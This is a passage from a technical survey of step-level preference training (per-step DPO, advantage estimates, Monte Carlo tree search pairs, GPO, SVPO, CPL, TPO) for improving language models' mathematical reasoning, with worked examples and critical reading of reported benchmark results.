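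The top row is whole-answer DPO, and the second row has the same form as Step-DPO. The second row's lead of 0.8 points over the first on MATH happens to match the lead that Lai and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter model. Most of Self-Explore's advantage appears only when the preferred text runs to the end of the solution, so Step-DPO may lose some accuracy by discarding the rest of the correct solution. The longer preferred text also makes the loss behave more like imitation of correct solutions, because most of the tokens in each pair then belong to the preferred text.

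The 2.8-point lead over whole-answer DPO on MATH is too large to attribute to the choice of test problems, but it comes from one model and one training run per row.

To see whether a better explorer would help, the team trained Mistral-7B on a smaller set of 5,800 pairs from different explorers. It reached 68.5% on GSM8K with its own continuations, but only 66.8% with those from the stronger DeepSeekMath-7B, about the same as whole-answer DPO at 66.6%. This fits the evidence that DPO works best on a model's own text. But Mistral-7B reached 69.1% with GPT-4, which identified the first error directly and wrote a correction in the style of the earlier steps. Lai and colleagues had found GPT-4's corrections slightly worse than the model's own steps. Matching the style may explain why the results differ, although a gap of 0.7 points on GSM8K is only nine problems.

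Self-Explore also made the model's answers less varied. When Hwang and colleagues sampled several solutions to each MATH problem and took a majority vote, the model with only rejection fine-tuning overtook Self-Explore at six samples. Self-Explore therefore helps mainly when the model gets one attempt at each problem.

### The value and the advantage of a step

Setlur and colleagues put the search for bad steps in the language of reinforcement learning. If $\mu$ is the policy that writes the rollouts, the value of step $s_k$ is

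$$Q_\mu(s_k) = P\big(\text{right answer} \mid x, s_{1:k}, \text{ rest written by } \mu\big)$$

The advantage of a step is the change in this probability that the step brings about:

$$A_\mu(s_k) = Q_\mu(s_k) - Q_\mu(s_{k-1})$$

For the first step, the earlier value is the chance of solving the problem from scratch. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is its value minus the value of the situation in which the agent takes it. The two definitions agree here because writing a step has no random side effects and earns no reward until the final answer.

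Suppose the model solves the baker's problem 55% of the time, and the faulty solution has these values:

| Step | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 60 rolls | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2. 40 buns | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 3. Rolls bring in 120 dollars | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4. Buns bring in 80 dollars (wrong) | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 5. Income is 200 dollars | 0.10 | 0 |
| 6. Profit is 110 dollars | 0 | −0.10 |

The drop from 0.6 to 0.1 gives line 4 an advantage of −0.5. The advantages add up to −0.55, which is the outcome (0) minus the chance of success at the start (0.55). This always holds, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. Advantages thus divide the blame for a failure among the steps, as credit assignment requires. They are difficult to estimate, and tree search is another way to do it.

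### Why the rollouts use the best of five

The policy $\mu$ could be the fine-tuned model itself, but Setlur and colleagues use a best-of-5 policy, which writes five continuations and succeeds if any of them is right. If one continuation succeeds with probability $p$, the best of five succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^5$. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so an estimate from one attempt has variance $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of success.

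| Value with one continuation | Variance | Value with best of five | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The variance shrinks as the value approaches 1, and with five tries most steps have a high value, which is the team's main reason for choosing best-of-5. However, the table shows that below a value of about 0.25, the best-of-5 estimate is noisier than the estimate from a single continuation. Using best-of-5 also changes which steps look bad. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 almost disappears, while a drop from 0.6 to 0.1 becomes a drop from 0.99 to 0.41. The best-of-5 policy therefore singles out mistakes that the model seldom recovers from and ignores moderate setbacks.

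The team's other reason is that best-of-5 is a stronger policy than the model itself, so training that improves on it should, in principle, improve the model more. A very large number of tries would be counterproductive because a single lucky continuation is enough to give a bad step a perfect score.

In the mathematics experiments, the team used a single best-of-5 rollout per step, so each estimate was 1 if any of five continuations succeeded and 0 otherwise. This is Self-Explore's test with five continuations instead of four.

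### The algorithm

Per-step DPO starts from a fine-tuned model and a set of problems with known answers. In its first part, which most of the experiments use on its own, it does the following for each problem:

1. The model writes several wrong solutions (eight in the experiments).
2. Rollouts estimate the value of every step in each wrong solution.
3. The algorithm finds the first step with the lowest value and cuts the solution off after it.
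4. The truncated solution becomes the rejected text, and a complete correct solution becomes the preferred text.

The second part applies the same procedure to solutions with the right final answer. It looks for the first step whose value is low compared with the others, cuts the solution off there, and uses the truncated text as another rejected item. Step-DPO and Self-Explore look for bad steps only in solutions that failed. On MATH, adding the second part lowered the error rate at every dataset size Setlur and colleagues tried.

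### The link to reinforcement learning

Theorem 6.1 of Setlur and colleagues concerns an idealised version of the algorithm, in which the pairs come from this process:

1. The reference model writes a prefix.
2. It writes two candidates for the next step.
3. A random draw picks the preferred candidate, following the Bradley-Terry formula with advantages in place of rewards: candidate $a$ beats candidate $b$ with probability $\sigma(A_\mu(a) - A_\mu(b))$.

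The theorem states that DPO on these pairs has the same optimal policy as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, which maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\sum_{k} \log \pi(s_k \mid x, s_{1:k-1}) \cdot e^{A_\mu(s_k)/\beta}\right]$$

This trains the model to imitate the reference model's own solutions, with a weight on each step. The weight is above 1 if the step raises the chance of success and below 1 if it lowers it.

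The proof is short. After any given prefix, the reference model writes step $s$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$, so the objective counts $\log \pi(s)$ with total weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,e^{A_\mu(s)/\beta}$. A weighted sum of log-probabilities is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(s_k \mid x, s_{1:k-1}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k \mid x, s_{1:k-1}) \, e^{A_\mu(s_k)/\beta}$$

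DPO's optimal policy has the same form, the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. The two are identical when the prefix is the prompt and the advantage is the reward $r$.

In the baker example, suppose the model writes the correct line 4, which has a value of 0.7, five times out of six, and otherwise writes the faulty one, which has a value of 0.1. The average value is 0.6, as before, so the advantages are +0.1 and −0.5. With $\beta = 0.3$, the setting for GSM8K, the odds of the correct line rise by a factor of $e^{0.6/0.3} \approx 7.4$, from 5 to about 37. The faulty line's probability falls from 17% to under 3%, and the chance of success after line 3 rises from 0.60 to 0.68.

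The practical algorithm departs from these conditions. It compares a complete correct solution with a truncated wrong one, so the two texts differ by much more than one step. As written, it also leaves the correct opening lines in the rejected text. If the preferred solution opens differently, those lines do not cancel, and training lowers their probability, just as whole-answer DPO does. According to the appendix, the data followed Self-Explore's procedure, which moves the opening into the prompt, so the team may have avoided this problem in practice.

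The labels also differ from those in the theorem. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the advantages of two candidates for the same step can differ by at most 1. Even at that maximum, the theorem's random draw would pick the better step only 73% of the time, whereas in practice the correct text is always preferred. With labels this certain, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, so it has no finite optimum like the one in the theorem. The theorem gives a reason to contrast steps by their advantage, but it does not show that the trained models reached the reinforcement learning optimum.

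Another result gives a lower bound on the improvement over the starting model. This bound shrinks when the advantages are overestimated, so even in theory the method depends on good estimates.

### What the wrong solutions are worth

To measure the benefit, Setlur and colleagues asked how much extra training data would have had the same effect. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH. The team fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama-2-7B on increasing amounts of this data and recorded how the error rate fell. Other methods on the same problems can then be compared against the resulting curve.

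| Training | Equivalent amount of synthetic data for ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solutions from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini | 1 times |
| Rejection fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | 2 times |
| Per-step DPO, using wrong solutions as well | 8 times |
| DPO on randomly paired right and wrong solutions | No gain over fine-tuning |

The doubling from rejection fine-tuning is surprising because a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the new solutions, while much stronger models wrote the ones they replaced. Part of the benefit comes from using up to four solutions per problem. But even with one solution per problem, accuracy was more than one percentage point higher with the model's own solutions. The team found that the untrained base model assigns these solutions a higher probability, and argues that it therefore has less need to memorise them.

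Eight times the data gives a modest gain, because ordinary fine-tuning improved slowly as data increased. Its error rate was roughly proportional to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the amount of data. At these rates, eight times the data cuts the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. A model that fails on 60% of MATH problems would then fail on 54%. The multiplier also counts only synthetic problems and leaves out the computation used for the rollouts.

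Setlur and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ for randomly paired DPO but still could not fully prevent a loss of accuracy. Pairing each correct solution with the wrong solution least similar to it in wording worked somewhat better, but not as well as per-step DPO. They also found that training with per-step DPO raised the average step value at every position in the solution, which random pairing did not do.

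With per-step DPO, the chance that at least one of five answers is right also kept improving. This is more encouraging than the loss of variety in Self-Explore, although a five-answer test would not reveal a loss that matters only with more samples.

### Spurious steps

Some of the benefit comes from unlearning the wrong or irrelevant steps that models pick up from solutions with the right answer. Setlur and colleagues call these steps "spurious". One of their examples is a problem about Betty, who wants a wallet that costs 100 dollars and has half the money. Her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents give twice as much. A fine-tuned model wrote:

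1. The grandparents gave 2 × 15 = 30 dollars.
2. Betty received 30 + 15 = 45 dollars in total.
3. The total amount Betty needs is 100 × 2 = 200 dollars.
4. Betty needs 100 / 2 = 50 dollars in total.
5. She still needs 50 − 45 = 5 dollars.

The answer, 5 dollars, is correct, but step 3 is nonsense. Fine-tuning on this solution makes step 3 more likely and teaches the model to write step 4 after it. On a new problem, the model may write something like step 3 and fail to recover. Advantage estimates can expose such a step because many rollouts from it end in wrong answers, even though this solution did not. The second part of the algorithm would then reject the text up to and including step 3.

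The team tested this explanation by deliberately making the problem worse. They used rollouts to find steps that usually led to wrong answers and inserted them into correct solutions. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the fine-tuned model that had supplied them, and it often wrote more such steps. Per-step DPO then improved its accuracy by more than 6%.

This repair works only if the model sometimes fails after the spurious step. If the model has learned to recover every time on the training problems, the rollouts succeed and the step looks harmless or even helpful. Training can then reinforce the step, which makes its next estimate even higher.

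### The star-graph experiment

Setlur and colleagues studied this risk in a small task, devised by Bachmann and Nagarajan, with a single hard step. The model sees a shuffled list of links between numbered points. The links form two paths from a centre, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given end point. For example:

- Links: 8–3, 3–10, 14–13, 10–1, 17–14, 8–17
- Centre: 8
- End point: 13
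- Answer: 8, 17, 14, 13

After writing 17, the model only has to look up each next link. Choosing between 3 and 17 is the hard part because it requires tracing the path back from 13. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to look up links, but the model memorises the first choice for each training graph, so on new graphs it guesses and is right about half the time.

The team used GPT-2, a model with 125 million parameters, and 30,000 training graphs. At every update, they estimated advantages from five rollouts per step and paired the best candidate for a step with the worst one after the same prefix. This procedure is closer to the theorem than the mathematics experiments were, because the pairs share a prefix and the estimates always come from the current model. They started per-step DPO at three points during fine-tuning:

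| Starting point | State of the fine-tuned model | Effect of per-step DPO on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration 60 | Under-trained | Error falls sharply |
| Iteration 200 | Lowest loss on held-out graphs | Error falls sharply |
| Iteration 580 | Over-trained | Same error as continued fine-tuning |

By iteration 580, the model had memorised the right first choice for the training graphs. Its rollouts on those graphs succeeded, so the first choice no longer stood out from the easy steps, and the pairs carried no useful signal about it. Rollouts on the training graphs could not show that the model still failed on new graphs.

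This suggests keeping fine-tuning short before collecting rollouts, or collecting them on problems the model has not seen. Both teams kept fine-tuning short in their mathematics experiments, where the model that generated the candidate solutions was trained for only two passes over the data. It is uncertain how closely large models resemble GPT-2 on this task, since memorising the solution to a word problem is less clear-cut than memorising one number.

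### GPO: training on what follows a critical step

The methods so far mostly look for the worst step. *GPO* (Guided Pivotal Optimization; Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the step with the highest advantage, called the critical step. It estimates advantages with four rollouts per step, then generates one correct and one wrong continuation from the critical step. The two complete solutions form a DPO pair. GPO can also choose starting points for reinforcement learning.

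Both solutions contain the critical step, so its probability cancels in the DPO loss. GPO therefore trains the model on what to do after that step, when success has just become more likely, but does not directly make the step itself more likely. The loss still penalises the whole wrong continuation, including sound steps that follow an error.

The GPO paper has a theorem much like that of Setlur and colleagues, with a proof that follows theirs. It shows that DPO on pairs of single steps, with preferences based on advantage, has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues describe this single-step version as a conceptual variant. The pairs they actually use are long continuations labelled by the final answer, so the theorem does not cover them.

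The main experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already trained to write long chains of reasoning. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Benchmark | Before training | Whole-answer DPO | DPO with GPO | Gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 71.6% | 82.4% | 86.8% | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 2.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 60.0% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 1.1 |
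| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.1% | 57.1% | 58.9% | 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 38.8% | 48.3% | 51.9% | 3.7 |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 6.7 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 16.7% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 6.7 |

The gains on the two AIME sets are two problems each. The gain on MATH is more reliable, and GPO also improved MATH results by 1.8 to 3.0 points with three other preference losses. The choice of step seems to matter. In the reinforcement learning version, accuracy on MATH was 87.9% with critical steps and 79.9% with randomly chosen ones, which was about the same as without GPO.

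More rollouts helped GPO, with gains levelling off after about 12 per step. This is compatible with the Self-Explore result. GPO uses the share of rollouts that succeed, so more rollouts make its estimate more precise. Self-Explore checks whether all rollouts fail, so more rollouts change which steps meet that criterion.

Yu and colleagues also asked 50 students to choose the most critical step from four options in each of five failed solutions. Between 44% and 88% chose the step GPO had picked, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But in the problem with the highest agreement, GPO's step is where the model miscounts a list of objects. A mistake should lower the chance of success, so it is odd that this step had the highest estimated advantage. Noise is one possible reason, since there were only four rollouts per step.

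A larger doubt is that the starting scores in the GPO paper are low. It reports 71.6% on the 500 MATH problems and 13.3% on AIME 2024 before training, while *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) lists 94.1% and 52.3% for the same model without further training. These higher figures also exceed every score in the GPO paper after training. Yu and colleagues set a maximum length of 4,096 tokens for the mathematics tasks, which is short for a model that reasons at length. If the limit also applied during testing, it would have cut off many solutions before the answer, and some of the gain could come from learning to finish sooner. GPO and whole-answer DPO had the same settings, so GPO's lead is still evidence in its favour, but it may not carry over to tests in which the model has room to finish.

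## Pairs from tree search

A tree search grows many partial solutions together, whereas Self-Explore and per-step DPO start from a finished wrong solution and test each of its steps with separate rollouts. The search branches at each step and spends more effort on the promising branches. It ends with several alternatives for the same step, each with an estimated value, and two alternatives with the same prefix can form a preference pair.

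Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) based a training loop on this idea in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*. Liu and colleagues call the method MCTS-DPO.

### How the search works

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) comes from programs that play board games. Go has too many possible continuations to check them all, so a program explores a sample and records how well each move turned out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces the technique from the Go program AlphaGo to language models.

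In a reasoning problem, the root of the tree is the problem itself. Every other node is a partial solution, and every branch is one more step. The search repeats four operations:

1. Selection: starting at the root, it follows the step with the highest score until it reaches a node that has no branches yet.
2. Expansion: the model writes several candidates for the next step. For mathematics, Xie and colleagues use five candidates for the first step and three for each later one.
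3. Evaluation: the search continues from a new step to the end of the solution and computes a reward.
4. Backup: the reward updates the value of every step on the path back to the root.

The selection score is the PUCT rule. From a partial solution $s$, the search picks the step $a$ that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c \cdot p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the step's value, and $p(a \mid s)$ is the model's probability for the step, adjusted for its length. $N(s)$ counts the visits to the partial solution and $N(s,a)$ the visits to the step. The second term is a bonus for steps with high model probability but few visits, and $c$ scales this bonus.

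Suppose the search has reached the end of line 3 in the baker's problem, with $c = 1$ and 12 visits so far:

| Candidate for line 4 | Q | Probability | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buns bring in 40 × 3 = 120 dollars | 0.6 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Buns bring in 40 × 2 = 80 dollars | −0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.22 | −0.28 |
| A tray of buns brings in 30 dollars | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

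The search tries the third candidate next because it hasn't visited that candidate yet. After that visit, the candidate's bonus drops to 0.45. The search then goes back to the first candidate unless the third candidate's value is above about 0.33.

### The reward and the backup

Xie and colleagues score a solution, finished or not, by adding two numbers. The first is 1 if the final answer is right, −1 if it is wrong, and 0 if the solution is unfinished. The second is the probability the model itself gives to the option "correct" when prompted to judge whether the solution so far is heading in the right direction.

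The reward $r$ for a step is the change in this total. If the model's confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.3 after the faulty line 4, that line earns −0.4. The backup then computes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the partial solution after the step. $V(s')$ is the average Q of the steps that follow it, weighted by their visits, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A step that earns little itself can therefore have a high value if it leads to good solutions.

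The self-evaluation prompt also shows the model an example answer taken from the known solution, so the evaluation is not entirely independent. With the example answer, the score ranks a correct MATH solution above an incorrect one 76.6% of the time, compared with 48.1% without it, which is about the same as guessing. On GSM8K, the score does so 74.7% of the time with the example answer and 62.0% without it.

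Self-evaluation also contributes little to the search. Before any preference training, a search guided only by answer correctness solved 84.4% of GSM8K problems, and adding self-evaluation raised this to 85.8%. This may be because, in the formulas with $\gamma = 1$, the changes in confidence along a finished path add up to just the difference between confidence at its start and end.

### From the tree to a softened pair

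Xie and colleagues take one pair from each depth of the tree. Several partial solutions at a given depth may have branches, so they choose one that the search has visited often and whose branches differ widely in visit count. The next step from that partial solution with the highest Q becomes the preferred item, and the one with the lowest Q the rejected item.

In one of their example trees, for a chemistry question, the model gave two competing last steps almost the same probability, 0.380 for the better one and 0.388 for the worse one. The search separated them, giving the better step a Q value of 0.71 and the worse one −0.45.

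Q values from a short search are noisy, and Xie and colleagues run only five search iterations per step. They therefore soften each label according to the visit counts $N_w$ and $N_l$ of the preferred and rejected steps:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N_w/N_l + 1}$$

$$\ell = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Here $h$ is the log-ratio of the preferred step minus that of the rejected step. The first term is the DPO loss, and the second is the same loss with the labels swapped. If the preferred step has 9 visits and the rejected step has 3, $\alpha$ is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25, which corresponds to a 75% probability that the label is correct.

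At the start of training, this halves the strength of the update compared with a label treated as certain. Equal visit counts give $\alpha = 0.5$ and no initial update. If the step with the higher Q has fewer visits than the other step, $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5 and training favours the step marked as rejected, despite its lower Q.

Softening the labels also gives the loss a finite optimum, which ordinary DPO lacks when labels are certain. The minimum lies where $\beta h = \log(N_w/N_l)$, or about 1.1 in the example. This limit is loose in practice. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Xie and colleagues use, the odds of the preferred step over the rejected one could grow about 59,000-fold before the loss reaches its minimum.

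### Why each round needs new pairs

MCTS-DPO generates new pairs as the model changes, whereas the pairs that Lai and colleagues released for Step-DPO stay fixed. In each round, the current model runs tree search on a batch of problems, and DPO trains it on the resulting pairs. The updated model then runs the search on the next batch.

Two theorems by Xie and colleagues support this design. The first concerns training pairs drawn from a fixed source. If the current model often gives a wrong answer that the source almost never produces, the pairs will probably never contain that answer, so nothing in training lowers its probability. Training can reach zero loss on every pair and the model can still give the wrong answer. If the source produces that answer with a probability of at most 0.1% per draw, the chance that 100 rounds of pairs all miss it is at least 80%.

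In the second theorem, the pairs always come from the latest model, and each round of training brings the loss to zero. The rejected answer then has zero probability and cannot appear again. Every round removes at least one wrong answer, so eventually only the best answer remains.

The second theorem describes an ideal case. In practice, a language model can write an enormous number of wrong answers, and training never reaches zero loss. The softened loss cannot reach zero even in principle, since its minimum for $\alpha = 0.25$ is about 0.56. Neither theorem depends on tree search or on pairs of steps, so they support using fresh data for DPO in general.

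In the experiments, accuracy on held-out questions rose and fell in cycles during training. Xie and colleagues explain this with an example of three answers, ranked from best to worst. One round pairs the first with the second and makes the second less likely. If that round ends too early, the second answer turns up again, and a later round that pairs it with the third makes it more likely. The model can repeat this cycle indefinitely. They recommend several passes of optimisation on each round's pairs.

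The swings also make the results harder to interpret, because the final score depends on when training stops. Xie and colleagues stopped when performance levelled off, after training on about 30% of the data in mathematics and 50% in commonsense reasoning. They evaluated on validation sets. If they used the same sets to decide when to stop, the reported scores are probably somewhat too high.

### Steps against whole answers

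The main experiments used Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems. ARC-Challenge contains science exam questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. For whole-answer DPO, Xie and colleagues used a comparable computing budget and applied the same correctness check and self-evaluation to complete solutions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
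|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 75.9% | 28.9% | 60.6% | 54.1% |
| Step pairs, all from the starting model | 79.9% | 31.9% | 70.8% | 68.5% |
| Whole-answer DPO, new pairs each round | 79.7% | 32.9% | 75.3% | 63.1% |
| Step pairs, new pairs each round | 80.7% | 32.2% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| Step pairs, new pairs each round, with reference solutions in the search | 81.8% | 34.7% | – | – |

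The main gains, shown in the last row, are from 75.9% to 81.8% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 34.7% on MATH. They depend on adding the steps of known correct solutions to the search. Without those solutions, training on steps scored 32.2% on MATH, slightly below whole-answer DPO at 32.9%.

On ARC-Challenge the order reverses, with 76.4% for step pairs and 75.3% for whole-answer pairs. The two results show no reliable advantage for either kind of pair. The 0.7-point gap on MATH could come from the choice of test problems, and the 1.1-point gap on ARC-Challenge would be only 13 of the 1,172 questions.

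The evidence for step pairs is much stronger on CommonsenseQA, where they lead by 11.7 points. But Mistral-7B trained to answer directly, without reasoning, scored 79.3% there, higher than every method in the table. Xie and colleagues found that longer reasoning could mislead the model when it lacked the relevant knowledge. In a similar set of science questions, the trained model was asked what increases in the atmosphere after deforestation. It correctly said that deforestation releases carbon dioxide, but then reasoned that this would help plants grow and concluded that oxygen would increase.

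New pairs in each round helped much more on commonsense questions than on mathematics, adding 5.6 points on ARC-Challenge but only 0.3 on MATH. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the starting model, which had already been trained on similar mathematics problems and could therefore produce good pairs from the beginning.

On MATH, sampling many solutions from the starting model and taking a majority vote scored above 35%, higher than a single answer from any of the trained models.

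### The accuracy of the labels

Xie and colleagues attribute the weak result on MATH to the quality of the labels. Without reference solutions, 81.2% of the training labels were correct, compared with 97.9% when reference solutions were used.

A wrong label does more damage than a missing one because it pushes the model in the wrong direction. If all pairs had equal weight, 100 pairs with 81 correct labels would have the net effect of about 62 correct pairs, because the 19 wrong labels would cancel 19 correct ones. If 97.9% of the labels were correct, the net effect would be that of about 96 correct pairs. Knowing where a solution goes wrong helps only if the label is right, and a search usually provides less evidence about a single step than an answer check provides about a complete solution.

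This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The reference solutions also add correct steps to the training data, including some the model might never have written, so part of the 2.5-point gain on MATH may come from learning those steps. The main comparison has no whole-answer run with the same solutions, which would have shown whether better labels help step-level training more than whole-answer training.

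*TPMM-DPO* (2026) isolates the effect of label noise, though outside mathematics. It trains a 3-billion-parameter model on dialogue preferences with several rounds of whole-answer DPO. With clean labels, the score rose from 58.2 to 63.9 over the rounds. At a noise level of 0.3, ordinary DPO scored 53.2, and the gap between its implied rewards oscillated strongly. Noise may therefore also have contributed to the swings in MCTS-DPO, although Xie and colleagues do not test this.

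### SVPO: adding a value model

MCTS-DPO reduces each comparison in the tree to a label and a visit ratio, and discards the Q values. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SVPO, which keeps the Q values and gives the language model a small output layer that predicts the value of a partial solution on a scale from −1 to 1.

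This value model first learns to reproduce the Q values from the search. Preference training then uses a loss with three main terms:

- The DPO loss on the two steps.
- A margin loss, which is zero once the predicted value of the preferred step exceeds that of the rejected step by 0.5.
- A penalty on the squared difference between two gaps, the one in the policy's implied rewards and the one in the predicted values. It only adjusts the policy, to keep its preferences on the same scale as the value model's.

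Chen and colleagues also train the model to imitate correct solutions, to keep it from degenerating. They pair alternatives for the same step, steps at the same depth of different branches, and steps with the ends of failed solutions. The last two kinds of pairs have different prefixes, so the prefix terms do not fully cancel.

The main test used DeepSeekMath-7B, which could run Python code in its solutions. Fine-tuning alone scored 56.9% on MATH, whole-answer DPO 57.1% and SVPO 59.5%. Without the squared penalty that links the policy to the value model, SVPO scored 58.3%, so about half of its 2.4-point lead over whole-answer DPO depends on that link. The remaining 1.2 points may not come from step pairs alone, because the version without the penalty still trained the value layer.

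The value model can also be used after training to choose which of several next steps proposed by the policy to continue. Keeping the best partial solution at each step raised the MATH score to 64.4%, and keeping the best three raised it to 67.2%. This works only if the predicted values are comparable across branches. When Chen and colleagues removed the training on Q values and left only the margin loss, the score with three partial solutions was 56.7%, lower than with no value model.

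### CPL: weighting pairs by advantage

*CPL* (Critical Plan Step Learning; Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changed both what the search explores and how the loss uses the results. The model first writes a plan, such as which quantity to calculate next, and gives the full solution only in the last step, so most branches of the tree are different plans rather than different calculations. Wang, Chen and colleagues expected plans to carry over better to other subjects.

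Their loss, Step-APO, inserts the values from the search:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-APO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h - (V_w - V_l)\big)$$

$V_w$ and $V_l$ are the values of the partial solutions after the preferred and rejected steps. Because both steps start from the same prefix, $V_w - V_l$ is also the difference between their advantages. If this difference is zero, the loss is ordinary DPO.

For plan steps, the average value difference was between 0.6 and 0.8. With a difference of 0.7, the weight of the first update is $\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.67$, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. It falls to 0.5 only when the policy's preference, $\beta h$, reaches 0.7. Training therefore gives more weight to the choices that affect the outcome most. This may also reduce the harm from wrong labels, since pairs with a small value difference are the easiest to mislabel.

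Wang, Chen and colleagues compared three losses on data from the same first round of search, again with DeepSeekMath-7B:

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 36.3% | 63.8% | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| Whole-answer DPO | 37.7% | 69.3% | 43.9% | 24.2% |
| Ordinary DPO on step pairs | 37.9% | 69.8% | 42.7% | 25.3% |
| Step-APO | 40.6% | 71.1% | 48.8% | 31.3% |

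Splitting the solutions into steps made almost no difference on MATH, about nine problems out of 5,000. Adding the values to the loss gained another 2.7 points. This is further evidence that the usefulness of step pairs depends on the information about their quality.

Step-APO also did best on coding and science, although the model trained only on mathematics. The coding test has only 164 problems and the science test 198, so the lead over fine-tuning alone amounts to ten coding problems and five science questions. The evidence that plans help is even weaker. In a separate comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, fine-tuning on plans scored 59.5%, compared with 58.9% for fine-tuning on ordinary solutions.

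### TPO: learning from a ranked list

*TPO* (Tree Preference Optimization; Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024) trains on a ranked list of branches from a tree, whereas a pair uses only two. Any two solutions with different scores contribute a DPO term, with the higher-scoring one preferred, so a list of ten solutions can give up to 45 comparisons. The weight of each comparison grows with the difference in score and with the distance between the two solutions in the model's current ranking, especially near the top.

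TPO also matches the steps of two solutions by position and gives more weight to pairs of steps with similar meanings, so that small differences between nearly identical steps still count.

Liao and colleagues built the trees in their experiments without MCTS. They took the problems from the Step-DPO dataset, each with one right and one wrong solution, and had Qwen2-7B-Instruct produce eight more solutions by branching off from steps of the right one. ChatGPT then scored all ten from −100 to 100, using the right solution as a reference. The labels therefore depend on ChatGPT's judgement rather than on search statistics.

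On MATH, whole-answer DPO scored 54.3% and TPO 55.5% with Qwen2-7B-Instruct. With DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, the scores were 48.7% and 51.3%. Removing the ranked list lowered the average score over four mathematics tests by 2.4 and 1.2 points for the two models, while removing the step weights lowered it by only 0.4 and 0.3. Most of the benefit thus comes from comparing more solutions rather than from finer feedback on steps. TPO also trained on more solutions per problem than DPO did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking loss.

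Despite the gains in mathematics, Qwen2-7B-Instruct got worse at coding. Its HumanEval score fell from 75.0% to 65.9% after TPO, and to 68.3% after DPO. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model lost some of what it had learned from earlier training on code. DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, which specialises in mathematics, improved from 56.1% to 59.2% on the same test.

### Later uses of trees

Papers from 2026 still use search to make pairs, but not always pairs of steps. *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization* (2026) applies MCTS to problems with images, then trains on pairs of complete solutions. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) still uses step pairs and refreshes them periodically. It uses one set of pairs for short descriptions of the steps and another for their detailed content, much like CPL's split between plans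 and solutions. It estimates the chance of success with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that takes less compute than running many rollouts from every prefix.

Tree search is also used in reinforcement learning. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers seldom use MCTS for this because its rollouts run one after another, whereas language models generate text most efficiently in parallel. Their method, Tree-GRPO, generates several complete attempts in parallel, then branches from randomly chosen points. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for its tree. They show that when every attempt either succeeds or fails, the resulting update has the same form as DPO on step pairs and differs only in its weight.

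These comparisons within a tree need enough branches to be reliable. Ji and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that required several web or document searches, and training collapsed when they used only within-tree comparisons and few branches. With more branches, the model scored 34.6%, compared with 31.4% for independent attempts at the same budget. Adding a comparison across all the trees for a question raised the score to 36.4% and prevented the collapse when there were few branches.

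## Full-Step-DPO: weighting every step by a reward model

CPL gives more weight to pairs of steps whose values differ widely. Full-Step-DPO also uses weights, but it trains on every step of a complete correct solution and a complete wrong one, and weights each step using a process reward model (PRM).

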